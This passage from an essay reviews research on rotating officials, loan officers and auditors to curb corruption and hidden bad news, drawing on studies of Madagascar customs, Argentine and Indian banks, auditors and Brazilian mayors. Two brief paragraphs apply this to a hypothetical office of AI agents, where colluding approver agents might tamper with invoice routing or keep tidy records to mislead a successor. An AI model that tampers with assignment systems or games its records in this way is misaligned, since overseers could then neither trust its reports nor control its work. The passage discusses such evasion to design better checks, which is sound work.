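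These findings are consistent with collusion, although Coviello and Gagliarducci have no direct evidence that any mayor broke the law. The mayor appoints the municipal manager who runs each auction, and the share of auctions run by one manager rose by about a fifth with each additional term. Newly elected mayors are more likely to replace that manager. Part of the benefit of a new mayor may therefore come from breaking up a team, which moving one official at a time might not achieve.

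### Choosing one's own inspector

Customs computers in more than 100 countries can assign import declarations to inspectors at random, much like the rematching in Abbink's laboratory. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2023) examines what happened to this safeguard in Toamasina, Madagascar's main port. About 16 inspectors worked there, each earning about $11,000 a year and overseeing the collection of about $17 million in annual taxes. They dealt repeatedly with a few dozen brokers, who file declarations for importers. Inspectors and brokers often socialised, and some brokers were former customs officials.

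The rules required the computer to give each declaration to whichever active inspector had the fewest pending. An inspector who handled 6% of the port's declarations should therefore have handled roughly 6% of each broker's. Chalendard and colleagues looked for inspector-broker pairs that were matched much more often than this, using simulations to allow for chance. Such pairs accounted for 10% of declarations between January 2015 and November 2017.

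These declarations tended to carry higher taxes and more signs of undervaluation, yet the inspectors cleared them faster and were less likely to report fraud. The pattern held after Chalendard and colleagues allowed for inspectors' workload, their familiarity with a broker, and their experience with particular goods. They observed no bribes, but they conclude that brokers were paying IT staff or the port manager to send declarations to the inspectors they preferred. They estimate that without the scheme, these declarations would have yielded 26% more tax and the port's total revenue would have been 3% higher.

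Brokers would have had no reason to pay for a particular inspector if any inspector would have served them equally well, so the manipulation is indirect evidence that personal ties mattered to the scheme and that random assignment threatened it. New inspectors were less involved than established ones. The most deeply involved inspectors received the most valuable declarations and so collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues, which means a manager who relied on revenue figures to decide whom to remove would have kept them.

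After seeing the early results, the head of customs sanctioned several inspectors, suspended the head of the IT department, and had an outside company, GasyNet, take over assigning declarations. GasyNet began assigning them with its own software on 18 November 2017, and the suspicious pairings almost disappeared, but they came back about four months later. IT staff had apparently switched off the alerts GasyNet received for some new declarations, and had then assigned those declarations themselves. They withheld 1,275 of 17,736 declarations, or about 7%. Many of these went to inspectors whom the same brokers had favoured before the reform.

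The sanctions and the new software arrived together, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the initial drop. The declarations that GasyNet did assign are better evidence that random assignment continued to work where it applied. Suspicious pairings remained rare among them, except when strikes left fewer inspectors on duty, and inspectors gave the few chance pairings no special treatment. But the withheld declarations were lucrative enough that, by a rough estimate, the port would have collected 2.6% more revenue over the period without the workaround, nearly as much as it had been losing before. GasyNet discovered the workaround by comparing the declarations it had assigned with those that had cleared customs, and better IT systems eventually ended it.

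### Partners who follow the official

A transfer can also fail because the official's partners move too. Wang Min had been a senior Communist Party official in Jiangsu province before he became party secretary of Liaoning in 2009. Many Jiangsu businessmen followed him there and bribed him to win public contracts, according to Shi and colleagues. In 2016, prosecutors charged him and businessmen connected to him.

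Shi and colleagues looked for the same pattern across 296 Chinese cities from 2000 to 2011, measuring investment by the registered capital of new firms. When a leader moved from one city to another, investment in the new city by owners from the old one rose by almost 3%. The published version (2021) reports a similar figure. Investment in the opposite direction did not rise, nor did investment between the two cities before the transfer. Firms could rarely have prepared for a move, because superiors decide on transfers at irregular intervals.

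The increase appeared only among private firms, and mainly in industries where official favours are especially valuable. This pattern suggests corruption, although a leader might simply reassure investors who already know his record. Leaders whom firms followed were also more likely to be prosecuted for corruption later. The firms that followed them survived longer than others while the leader stayed, but did worse than unconnected firms once he left. Moving the leader therefore withdrew his protection from the firms that stayed behind, even as he began to offer it elsewhere.

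Zhang, who co-wrote the study, suggested why officials might bring old partners along. *Moving “Umbrella”* (2017), a summary of his talk by the Hong Kong research institute HKUST IEMS, quotes him as saying that when officials are transferred, it is "hard for them to immediately establish trust with local businesses". Advocates of rotation hope for this effect, but it also makes a trusted partner from the previous post more valuable.

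*Cadre Rotation and Campaign Mobilization in China's Anticorruption Enforcement* found little sign in provincial data from 1998 to 2013 that outsiders enforce the rules more strictly than locals do. The share of rotated officials in a province made little difference to anti-corruption enforcement, which responded strongly to national campaigns. Enforcement is an imperfect guide to corruption, however, because a province may have fewer cases either because it has less corruption or because officials are ignoring it.

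### When a new pairing helps

Rematching works best when a corrupt deal depends on two particular people trusting each other, and neither can follow the other or find someone they trust as much. Abbink's fixed pairs met this condition by design, and the brokers' preference for certain inspectors suggests that Toamasina largely met it too. The condition did not hold at Serbia's border posts in the 1990s, where, according to research that U4 cites, rotation failed because corrupt networks could adapt quickly to new crossings. At a customs division in Shenzhen, several rounds of rotation failed because the division had copied its bribery practices from other divisions. A newcomer from one of those divisions would have known what to do without having met anyone involved, much as players in the theory of random rematching can keep to a norm among strangers. Family or community ties may also outlast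 a transfer.

Rotation also works only if the people who profit from corruption have no control over who meets whom. A computer assigned the pairs in Abbink's experiment, but staff who run a real rotation can be bribed. In Mexico, a secretary in the customs administration sold a secret rotation schedule to organised criminals, who could then tell which officers would be working where. Customs officials in Benin paid for transfers to lucrative posts and then extracted more money there, partly to recover what they had paid. Some researchers also warn that corrupt superiors can use transfers to punish subordinates who refuse to take part.

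In a payments office run by AI agents, the software that routes invoices to the approving agents plays the same role as Toamasina's IT department. If a colluding agent can alter the routing or keep some invoices out of it, shuffling the approvers may achieve little. The company could use GasyNet's check and compare the randomly assigned invoices with the invoices it paid, as long as the agents cannot edit either list.

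## The successor as a check: evidence from bank lending and auditing

GasyNet uncovered the workaround at Toamasina by comparing two lists that should have matched. Rotation allows a similar comparison between two people's accounts of the same work. Jacob and Levitt (2003), for example, followed school classes as they moved between teachers in order to identify teachers who had manipulated test scores. If one teacher has inflated a class's scores, the class is unlikely to score as well under the next teacher.

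Expecting such a comparison may also lead people to disclose problems before they leave. This matters even where nobody is corrupt, because people hide bad news about their own work for ordinary reasons, such as wanting a promotion.

### Why an officer might own up

*Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) sets out this reasoning in a model of a bank. A loan officer recommends how much to lend to a company and tells the bank how likely the company is to repay. Bad news about the company suggests that her recommendation was unwise, which gives her a reason to hide it. But reporting the news also shows that she can spot trouble. She hides it if the bad loan would harm her reputation more than spotting the problem would help.

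Some made-up numbers show how rotation can change her decision. Suppose half of all officers are skilled, so the bank starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that any given officer is. A skilled officer's loans turn out well 80% of the time and an unskilled officer's 20%. When a loan goes bad, a skilled officer notices 75% of the time and an unskilled one 25%. If she reports a bad loan, the bank's estimate of the chance that she is skilled falls to 43%. If she will keep the client indefinitely and the bank expects officers to stay silent about bad loans, silence leaves the estimate at 50%, so she says nothing.

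Now suppose another officer will take over the client. The newcomer did not make the loan, so she has no reason to hide its problems, and she has a 50% chance of noticing them. If she reports them, the bank concludes that her predecessor both lent badly and failed to notice, and its estimate of the predecessor falls to 8%. If the newcomer finds nothing, the estimate rises to 62%. If the first officer stays silent, the bank's estimate of her therefore averages 35%, below the 43% she gets by admitting the problems.

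Rotation does not always lead officers to report bad loans. If skilled officers notice bad loans only 60% of the time and unskilled ones 40%, noticing one is weaker evidence of skill. An officer's estimated chance of being skilled would then be 27% if she reported a bad loan, but would average 40% if she stayed silent, even with a successor due to take over.

A struggling company may recover, so an officer with a year or more left in a posting gains by waiting. The model therefore predicts that officers will hide bad news in the middle of a posting and disclose it towards the end.

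### Three-year postings at a bank in Argentina

Hertzberg and colleagues tested these predictions on records from the small and medium business division of a large multinational bank in Argentina. The records covered 1,248 companies and 100 loan officers from December 1997 to December 2004, but the main analysis stops in December 2001 because of a gap in the data from other banks.

Every month, officers gave each of their companies a risk rating from 1 to 5. They had to give a 4 or 5 to companies in default or foreclosure, but they used their own judgement to choose between 1, 2 and 3, with 3 the riskiest. The bank recommended that no officer keep a company for more than three years. In practice, an officer who still had a company after 33 months had a 58% chance of losing it in the next three months.

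The bank often moved companies in default to a specialist, so comparing companies that changed officers with those that did not would have been misleading. Hertzberg and colleagues relied instead on the three-year rule, because the date an officer's time ran out depended only on when she had taken over. Argentina's central bank collects banks' ratings of companies, so they could also see how other banks rated the same companies in the same months. If a company's finances worsened, all its banks should have noticed, whereas an approaching rotation at one bank should have affected only that bank's ratings.

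A useful rating separates companies that will default from companies that won't. When an officer had handled companies for one year, those rated 2 were 20 percentage points more likely to default within the next twelve months than those rated 1, after adjusting for other banks' ratings. By the end of the second year this gap had disappeared, so the choice between a 1 and a 2 gave the bank no information about default that it couldn't get elsewhere. By the end of the third year, when the officer was about to be rotated, the gap was 28 points. Officers had been giving risky companies good ratings, then downgraded those companies as the handover approached.

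The bank also had a computer program that rated companies from their financial statements, repayment history and collateral, without using the officer's judgement. If the companies had become easier to assess in the third year, the program's ratings should also have become more accurate, but they did not. Officers collected the program's data throughout, which suggests that they kept gathering information at a steady rate and changed only what they reported.

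Some officers kept their companies beyond the third year after all. Their ratings had improved beforehand just as much as those of officers who moved, so expecting a successor was enough to improve the ratings. Hertzberg and colleagues suggest that a bank could therefore choose at random whom to rotate, which would keep the incentive to disclose while moving fewer people.

Hertzberg and colleagues measured how bad news affected officers' careers by counting the companies the bank later assigned to each officer. Officers who downgraded a company in the third year went on to manage 15% fewer companies. If the successor made the downgrade instead, the original officer's loss was two to five times as large, depending on the estimate. The successor's own career did not suffer if she reported the bad news within six months of taking over. Downgrades were about ten times as common in the six months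 before an expected rotation as in the six months after it, which fits the idea that officers were disclosing problems while they still could. The ratings given by the oldest quarter of officers, who had more established reputations, showed no such change, and bad news did not significantly affect these officers' careers.

The career results also count against collusion as the main reason officers hid bad news. If officers had been protecting companies in return for favours, the bank should have seen a mid-relationship downgrade as a sign of honesty. Instead, it gave less business to officers who made such downgrades. Rotation at this bank seems to have worked mainly by letting managers compare two officers' reports, which would help even if no officer had ever taken a bribe.

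The bank acted on the better information. In the *Journal of Finance* version of their study, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010) report that its lending decisions became more sensitive to officers' reports. In the earlier version, they also found that the bank lent more in total as rotation approached, presumably because it could now tell good borrowers from bad.

Every officer worked under a rotation rule, so the study cannot show how they would have behaved without one. It does show that the check worked for only part of each posting. Officers knew from the start that a successor would probably come, yet by the end of the second year their ratings had become useless for telling a 1 from a 2. In the model, the bank could get earlier disclosure by rotating officers more often. But the model leaves out the knowledge of a borrower that the bank loses when an officer moves on, and the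 officer's weaker incentive to learn about a borrower she will soon hand over.

### Crop loans in India

In *Costs of Job Rotation*, Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020) studied another bank that moved its loan officers after about three years, and found that performance got worse as the move approached. The bank was in India and partly state-owned, and the data covered more than 43,000 crop loans from 14 rural branches between 2005 and 2012. Each branch had one loan officer, its manager, who met borrowers in person and could approve small loans alone. A typical loan was 30,000 rupees (about $450), due in a single payment after twelve months.

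With this repayment schedule, an officer could tell which loans would fall due after she left. Officers left between the 33rd and 39th months of their postings, so loans from the first two years almost always came due while the officer was still there. Loans made from the 27th month onwards defaulted more often than earlier ones, and the gap widened as the end of the posting approached.

| Loans made in the | Increase in default rate over earlier loans | Same comparison, allowing for differences between borrowers |
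|---|---|---|
| last six months of the expected posting | 10 points | 11 points |
| last three months | 18 points | 14 points |
| last month | 22 points | 32 points |

The increases that Bhowal and colleagues write as 10%, 18% and 22% are percentage points. The average default rate was 63%, so the increases are roughly a sixth, more than a quarter and about a third of that average. Default here means only that the farmer had not repaid in full by the due date. About 27% of loans remained unpaid long enough for the bank to class them as non-performing.

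The obvious explanation is that officers took less care over loans that someone else would have to collect, but there are others. A new officer might collect fewer debts because she doesn't yet know the farmers, or because they feel no loyalty to her. The old officer might also have been evergreening, which means giving struggling borrowers new loans to pay off their old ones. The defaults would then appear when her successor refused to continue.

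Administrative delays allowed a test of these explanations, because some officers had to stay longer than planned and collect loans they had expected to leave behind. Those loans still defaulted at least 15 points more often than loans the same officers had always expected to collect. Inexperience and broken relationships cannot explain the difference, because no newcomer was involved. A successor's refusal to continue evergreening cannot explain it either, because an officer who had been hiding defaults that way could have kept doing so. Loans made in the final days of a posting also defaulted 35 to 43 points more often than loans made just after the change of officer, whereas inexperience would have made the later loans worse.

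The successors may have neglected the inherited loans as well. Loans made later in an officer's posting spent longer under the successor and were more likely to default. Bhowal and colleagues treat this evidence as only suggestive, but if a loan fails after two officers have handled it and nobody can tell who was at fault, neither has much to lose by doing less. Farmers whose loans had passed from one officer to another also waited about a month longer for their next loan, even if they had repaid the last one.

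### What a successor can prove

Bhowal and colleagues explain the contrast with Argentina by distinguishing between hard and soft information. Hard information can be verified by a third party, such as a missed payment or a figure in a company's accounts. Soft information, such as whether a farmer is honest or has relatives who would help after a bad harvest, rests on judgement and cannot be verified. An officer who conceals hard information risks exposure because her successor can find it and show it to a manager, but the successor has nothing to show if the officer never bothered to ask about a farmer's relatives.

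The Argentine companies had financial statements and made payments during the life of their loans, so a new officer had plenty to check. Most of the Indian farmers had no accounts and, because India does not tax farm income, no tax returns. There was also no public record of their past borrowing. They made no payments until their loans fell due, so there were no earlier warning signs.

Other differences between the banks could have contributed. Promotion at the Indian bank depended mostly on years of service, so exposure may have harmed officers less there than in Argentina. The studies also differed in what they measured. Hertzberg and colleagues studied whether officers told the truth about companies they already had as clients, whereas Bhowal and colleagues studied how carefully officers chose new borrowers. A departing officer could become both more honest about existing clients and more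 careless in choosing new ones.

The best evidence for the distinction therefore comes from within the Indian bank. The only hard information officers had was whether a farmer had defaulted on a previous loan from the same bank. Near the end of their postings, officers became less likely to lend to farmers who had defaulted. They seem to have taken more care over the one fact a successor could check, while choosing worse borrowers overall. A successor who opened the files would have found borrowers with better records than usual. Differences between the two banks cannot explain this pattern, because it appears among the same officers under the same promotion system.

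In the payments office, whether an invoice matches an order is hard information. If the approving agent has let mismatched invoices through, any successor with access to both documents can prove it. The agent's judgement that an unusual price is reasonable, or that a supplier's explanation is believable, is much softer information. Rotation could encourage the agent to keep its records tidy without improving these judgements. Even that effect assumes that a new model would expose an old one, and that the old one would change its behaviour because it expected this. The company could turn some soft information into hard information by requiring the agent to save the evidence behind each exception it allows.

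### Rotating auditors

Auditors check companies' accounts, and rotating them adds a check on the auditors' own work. The audit partner is the senior accountant who leads an audit. *Partner Rotation and PCAOB Inspections* (Winn, 2014) traces American partner rotation to a dispute in the 1970s. After a series of corporate scandals, Senator Lee Metcalf warned in 1977 that an accounting firm could come to identify with the managers it audited, and raised the option of making companies change firms after a set number of years. A commission set up by the accountants' professional body replied that firms could achieve the same benefits by changing the people on the audit. Firms that audited listed companies began rotating their lead partners in 1978. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 shortened the maximum term from seven years to five, and regulators then required partners to wait another five years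 before returning to the same client.

Supporters of rotation expect the departing partner to work harder, knowing that a colleague will soon read the files. Harvey Pitt, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued the opposite in testimony to Congress in 2012. He said an auditor spends the first two years learning where a client's problems are and stops caring in the last year or two, so that under a five-year limit "four-fifths of the period" is lost.

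### Measuring the quality of an audit

It is hard to find out who is right, because a careful audit and a careless one often end in the same report. If a company's accounts are accurate, even a careless auditor will be right to approve them. Researchers therefore rely on indirect signs of audit quality.

| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal accruals | The gap between a company's profit and its cash flow, beyond what a statistical model predicts | An unusual but honest year can look like manipulation |
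| Restatements | Published accounts that the company later corrects | Errors that nobody discovers do not count |
| Going-concern opinions | Auditors' warnings that a company may not survive | A warning may be excessive, and most companies are in no danger |
| Audit adjustments | Corrections that the auditor requires before publication | A rise may mean a better auditor or a worse set of draft accounts |

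Rotation makes some of these signs even harder to interpret. Suppose a new partner discovers an old error and the company restates its accounts. The audit has improved, but a researcher who counts restatements in the year they are announced will record a decline in audit quality. Assigning the restatement to the year of the original error avoids this problem, but then years that a new partner has re-examined will look worse than years that nobody has checked again.

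Studies of how long audit partners stay with a client have reached conflicting results, as Winn recounts. Carey and Simnett (2006) found that Australian partners who had served a client for more than seven years were less likely to warn that it might fail. Their clients were also more likely to meet or beat earnings targets, which can be a sign of lenient auditing. In Taiwan, however, Chen and colleagues (2008) found smaller abnormal accruals at companies with longer-serving partners. Chi and colleagues (2009) studied mandatory rotation in Taiwan directly and found no clear effect on abnormal accruals. Rotation may still have had an effect, since Bamber and Bamber (2009) warned that this measure is probably too noisy to detect one.

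Much of this research covers partners who could have stayed longer or left sooner, so it mixes the effect of time with the effects of whatever made them leave. Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *Determinants and Career Consequences of Early Audit Partner Rotations*, examined 3,973 partner changes at large American audit firms. Changes before the five-year limit tended to accompany restatements or critical findings by inspectors, unless an ordinary event such as a retirement explained them. Counting these early departures as routine rotation could make rotation appear to cause the problems that led to them.

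### More corrections in China, little change in the United States

The most favourable evidence for rotating audit partners comes from China. *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (2014) used data on audit adjustments, which show what the auditor changed in a company's draft accounts and are usually confidential, from 6,341 annual audits between 2006 and 2010. Adjustments were more frequent in a departing partner's last year before mandatory rotation and in the new partner's first year.

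ACCA (2018), an accountants' professional body, reports that the researchers found no evidence that new partners reversed their predecessors' corrections. Such reversals, made because the new partner disagreed with the old one, could also have explained some of the increase in the first year. One of the researchers told CUHK Business School that departing partners seem to want to clean up a client's accounts before handing them over.

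This resembles the behaviour of the loan officers in Argentina. Here too, if a partner corrects more errors in the final year because a successor is coming, some of those errors may have been present in earlier years. The results do not prove this, because companies might have made more mistakes around the time of a rotation, although it is not obvious why they would.

*On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, by Gipper, Hail and Leuz, found much less benefit in the United States. The study used confidential data from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audits of listed companies. According to CPA Practice Advisor, the data covered about 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms and 2,385 mandatory partner changes between 2008 and 2014. On average, audit quality did not decline as partners approached the five-year limit, and Gipper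 and colleagues found little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved it.

The difference may be partly because exposure was more embarrassing in China. Chinese partners had to sign their names on audit reports, as Winn points out, whereas the public could not see who had led an American audit during these years. A Chinese partner whose successor found a serious error could be embarrassed in front of clients and investors as well as colleagues. The two studies also used different measures, and those available in the United States may have missed corrections to draft accounts that resulted from rotation.

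### Successors who arrive early

Gipper and colleagues also found evidence of shadowing, in which an audit firm prepares the next partner before the current one leaves. A successor who follows the audit for a while can learn how the client's business works and which parts of its accounts need most attention, and is then less likely to miss something important.

Shadowing may also make the successor a weaker check. A partner who sat through last year's discussions may have accepted the predecessor's reasoning, or even contributed to it, which makes exposing a mistake awkward for both of them. The overlap also gives the predecessor a chance to explain away problems before anyone else examines them. In Cremer's model, cooperation survives the departure of members because generations overlap. In an audit firm, the same overlap can pass on both useful knowledge and a lenient attitude towards a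 client.

Gipper and colleagues do not show that shadowing cancelled out the benefits of a fresh look. Partners may have done good work throughout their five years, leaving a successor little to find. Firms also put in more work for less money early in a new partner's term. Audit hours rose and fees fell after a mandatory rotation, and both changes reversed as the term went on. Quality could have stayed the same because the extra hours offset the new partner's unfamiliarity.

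When several members of an audit team started with a client together, the change seemed to cause more disruption and was more likely to affect audit quality. Coviello and Gagliarducci's results from Italian towns suggested that a new mayor might be useful partly because the change breaks up a team. The audit results show the risk of breaking up a team that holds knowledge the organisation needs.

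### What auditors do in their last year

Winn tested Pitt's prediction in an experiment with experienced American auditors. Each had to divide a limited amount of time among several clients, including one they would begin auditing the following year. Some learned they would have to leave a particular client after the current audit, while others expected to keep it. Winn also varied the chance that the PCAOB would inspect that client's audit.

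Auditors who were about to leave a client planned to spend less time on it. They appeared to move the time to their future client rather than to their other current one. Yet when Winn asked the participants how they thought partners behaved, they said a departing partner would work slightly harder than usual. Surveys of auditors' opinions may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of rotation.

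The departing auditors also planned to spend a larger share of their audit time on documentation, and a smaller share on reviewing the financial statements and talking to the client's managers. This fits the pattern among the Indian loan officers. A successor will read the documentation, but can less easily judge whether a partner thought hard enough about the accounts or asked the managers the right questions.

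Winn also gave participants an error and asked how large a correction they would propose. Their answers did not depend on whether they were leaving, so the experiment does not support the idea that auditors stand up to managers more firmly once the relationship is ending. This differs from the increase in corrections in China, but Winn's participants were shown the error, while a partner in a real audit has to look for it first.

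A high risk of inspection made up for the lost effort. Auditors who expected both to leave and to face an inspection planned to spend about as much time on the client as auditors who expected neither. Auditors have more to fear from an inspector than from a colleague at the same firm, because the PCAOB can impose fines and refer serious cases to other authorities. Inspections can also take place at any stage of a partner's term, without anyone having to leave the client.

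Proposals to rotate whole audit firms rest on the same reasoning. A rival firm has less reason than a colleague to protect the departing partner, and cannot shadow the audit as easily. But Winn notes that most studies find no link between a firm's long service and poor audits, although many look at companies that chose to keep their auditor. The US House of Representatives passed a bill in July 2013 to prevent the PCAOB from requiring companies to change firms. Winn suggests that regulators considering such a rule should first ask whether inspections already provide the outside scrutiny they want from it.

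## Short-termism and lost expertise in public office

Near the end of their postings, the Indian loan officers chose worse borrowers, and the American auditors in Winn's study planned to spend less time on the clients they were about to leave. A departing ruler or mayor, who controls public money and decides who works for the government, can do more harm. Most research on the two drawbacks of rotation, short horizons and lost expertise, therefore concerns public office, although little of it studies rotation itself.

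### Why a secure ruler may steal less

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) starts with Feng Yu-hsiang, one of the warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s. Feng taxed people heavily, yet most of them apparently preferred him to the bandits he suppressed. Olson's explanation is that a roving bandit takes everything he can find because he will soon be gone, and people who expect this produce little. A "stationary bandit" who stays and keeps other thieves out collects more over the years by taking only part of what people produce. He also gains from keeping the peace and providing other public goods. If he receives a third of any increase in national income, he will spend on public goods until the last dollar spent adds only three dollars to that income.

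Such a ruler still sets whatever tax rate brings him the most revenue. By Olson's rule, he also gains from seizing any asset that will yield less in tax over his remaining tenure than it is worth today. Suppose a mill is worth 100 and yields 8 a year in tax. Ignoring interest, a ruler who expects to stay for twenty years will collect 160 by leaving it alone, but one who expects to stay for five will collect only 40, so he does better to seize it. A ruler with little time left also gains from refusing to repay his debts and from printing money. Olson suggests that this is why subjects could sincerely say "long live the king", and why hereditary rule could benefit them, since a king who cares about his heir plans beyond his own death.

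Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, and gives Stalin and Mao, who both ruled for decades, as counterexamples. A long horizon restrains a ruler who wants revenue, but it may only give a ruler with other aims more time to pursue them.

Olson also recognises that short terms need not lead to plunder. He accepts that democracies lose a good deal of efficiency because their leaders may expect even less time in office than autocrats. Yet people in secure democracies sign very long contracts and set up trusts for their great-grandchildren, because they expect the courts to enforce these whoever is in power. An organisation that rotates its officials can likewise limit theft through rules and checks that stay in place when the officials change.

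### Theft and bribery respond differently to tenure

*Instability and the Incentives for Corruption* (Campante, Chor and Do, 2008) argues that long tenure encourages a different kind of corruption. In its model, an official controls a pool of public resources and has a probability α of keeping his post from one period to the next. He can steal from the pool directly or take bribes from firms for licences to exploit part of it. Whatever he leaves untouched grows into the next period's pool.

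In the case of theft alone, if the official leaves an amount S, the next pool is AS^γ, where A measures productivity and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is lower when returns diminish faster. Leaving one more unit reduces what he takes now by 1 and adds αγAS^(γ−1) to what he can expect to take later. He leaves the amount at which this loss and gain are equal. Once the pool reaches a stable size, he steals a share 1 − αγ of it in each period. Campante and colleagues call the fall in this share as he becomes more secure the horizon effect.

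With bribery, by contrast, firms will pay more to an official who is likely to stay. Campante and colleagues call this the demand effect. Suppose a licence earns a firm 10 in every later period until the official loses his post and the licence becomes void. Ignoring interest, the licence is worth 10α/(1 − α) to the firm, and the official can demand some of that as a bribe. The table shows both calculations, with γ at 0.8.

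| Official's chance of staying each period | Share of the pool stolen | Value of a licence to a firm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 60% | 10 |
| 90% | 28% | 90 |

Theft falls steadily as the official's tenure becomes more secure, while licences are worth little until he is fairly secure and then become much more valuable. In the full model, where he can both steal and profit from licences, total corruption falls and then rises as his security increases, provided he can extract a large enough share of the firms' profits.

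Campante and colleagues found the same shape when they compared countries. Perceived corruption was lowest where chief executives had lasted about seven to nine years on average. They also found this pattern with other corruption indices, and when they measured how long parties rather than individuals had held power. However, these indices record what businesses and experts believe, and countries whose leaders last eight years differ from others in many ways.

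Seven to nine years is also a poor guide to how long a customs officer should stay at a border post, because an officer can have a short posting and still have a secure job. Similarly, Switzerland's presidency rotates each year among the seven members of its government, so counting presidents would make the country look extremely unstable. Campante and colleagues left Switzerland out of their preferred estimates for this reason.

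Mexico changed its president regularly too, but the Institutional Revolutionary Party held power for more than seven decades from 1929. Each president chose the party's next candidate, and by an unwritten rule nobody prosecuted former presidents. Companies seeking government contracts routinely budgeted for a commission to the official who approved them. New presidents did little to disrupt bribery because the party that protected it stayed in power.

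Brazil in the early 1990s illustrates the opposite problem. President Fernando Collor's party held only 6.3% of the seats in Congress when he took office, and many of his appointees expected to leave office soon. Campante and colleagues cite researchers who say this strengthened the temptation to "take the money and run". Corruption seems to have eased under his more secure successors, but in 1993 Brazil also tightened its procurement law and made officeholders disclose their assets, so greater security may not fully explain the improvement.

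### Selling tax districts for life

The Ottoman government once lengthened tenure partly to solve the problem that Olson describes. It had been auctioning the right to collect a district's taxes for terms of a few years, and a collector who might lose the district at the next auction had little reason to spare the peasants who farmed it. In 1695, the government began selling the right for life, in exchange for a large initial payment and smaller annual ones. It expected lifetime holders to take better care of the taxpayers, but it was also at war and needed the money.

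Many of the buyers lived in Istanbul and hired others on short contracts to collect the taxes. These collectors could therefore have as little reason as before to spare the peasants, even though the buyers held their rights for life. Longer tenure helps only if it changes the incentives of the people who do the work. Lifetime contracts also made the owners harder to replace.

### Mayors who cannot run again

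Term limits give politicians less reason to plan beyond a date that everyone knows in advance. Brazilian mayors can serve only two consecutive terms, so second-term mayors cannot run in the next election. Since 2003, Brazil's federal government has audited how towns spend federal money, choosing the towns by public lottery. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) uses audits of 476 towns to compare 270 first-term mayors with 206 second-term mayors.

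The audits linked 5.5% of the money to corruption under first-term mayors and 7.4% under second-term mayors. Rigged procurement accounted for most of the gap. After adjusting for differences between towns and between mayors, Ferraz and Finan estimated that mayors who could run again misappropriated 27% less, or about $55,000 per town.

The gap remained when Ferraz and Finan compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election, which suggests that second-term mayors didn't steal more just because they were more capable politicians. It also remained when they compared mayors with equal political experience, so it is less likely that second-term mayors stole more just because they had had more time to learn how. The gap was small in towns with local media or a public prosecutor, but reached nine percentage points in towns without local media. Learning would not easily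 explain that pattern. The prospect of an election could, because it should restrain mayors most where little else does.

These results can be reconciled with Coviello and Gagliarducci's finding that public contracts in Italy became more expensive the longer a mayor had served. Time already served allows relationships to develop, while time remaining gives a mayor something to lose, and rotation reduces both.

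Later audits make the Brazilian result less certain. Dahis, Mattsson and Sales (2025), in *Reelection Incentives and Corruption*, used the language model GPT-4 to classify 2,197 audit reports from 2003 to 2015, about 185,000 pages. Audits were 4.7 percentage points less likely to find any corruption under first-term mayors, but the number of cases and the share of money involved did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Among towns with close elections, the differences were small and not significant.

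The gap between first-term and second-term mayors was clear in the 2003–2004 audits that Ferraz and Finan used, close to zero for the two terms from 2005 to 2012, and large again from 2013 to 2015. Mayors elected in 2004 and 2008 were more likely to face prosecution within five years than those elected in 2000, but the risk fell sharply for those elected in 2012. Dahis and colleagues think the gap probably changed partly because of this shifting risk, along with changes in which parties' candidates won. A mayor with no further elections to win may still behave well if prosecutors can pursue him after he leaves office.

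### Between defeat and departure

Brazilian mayors who lose an election in October keep their powers until the end of the year. *Turnover* (Toral, 2024) compares towns where the mayor narrowly lost with towns where the mayor narrowly won. According to Toral's summary on the JOP Blog, *Lame-duck governments disrupt the bureaucracy and service delivery before leaving office*, a defeat increased dismissals of temporary workers by 42% and the hiring of permanent civil servants by 30% before the winner took over.

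Interviews and media reports suggested that some defeated mayors dismissed temporary staff to comply with hiring rules, since they would be more exposed to prosecution after leaving office. They also suggested that some hired permanent staff so that their successors would have less money to employ their own supporters. After an incumbent's defeat, the hiring of temporary workers rose by 99% at the start of the new mayor's term.

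Home visits by doctors and nurses, prenatal check-ups, consultations for small children and vaccinations fell by between 8% and 39% during the same few weeks. Some of the staff who provided these services had left, transport was less reliable, and supervision weakened. MIT's *In Brazil, a look at why health care declines around elections* quotes a health secretary in the state of Ceará, who told Toral that after a defeat, permanent staff "cross their arms because there's no manager to hold them accountable".

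An official whose posting ends on schedule usually hands over to a colleague, so he has no reason to spend the budget before a rival can. But his subordinates also know he will soon lose his power to reward or punish them. Toral recommends shortening the period between the election and the handover. Shorter notice of a rotation would also leave less time to disclose problems, as the Argentine loan officers did, or to prepare a successor.

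### When a new party replaces the staff

The damage continues after the new mayor takes office. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2018) also used close elections, to compare Brazilian towns where a new party won with towns where the ruling party held on. A change of party sharply increased the replacement of headmasters and teachers in schools that the town controlled. Pupils' test scores were then 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower. A loss of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the distribution to about the 47th or 48th percentile. This is a small effect for one child, but it applies across a whole town's schools.

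Non-municipal schools in the same towns showed no such decline. This counts against explanations such as a local recession or general political unrest, which should have affected all the schools. A replication, *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (2023), reproduced the main results with minor differences in computation.

In the *American Economic Review* version of the study, Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022) report that incoming parties appointed both managerial and junior staff across several public services, not just in schools. In *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption*, they found that the share of new municipal employees was 11 percentage points higher after a change of party, and that the hiring happened within a few months.

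It is hard to say how much of the fall in test scores came from lost expertise. A departing headmaster takes her knowledge of the teachers and pupils with her. But the new party may also choose her successor for loyalty rather than ability, and replacing several people at once leaves fewer colleagues who can explain how the school works. The defeated mayor may also have disrupted the school before any staff left. The estimate combines all these effects, so a routine exchange of two qualified headmasters would probably do less harm.

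### Protecting postal workers and moving administrators

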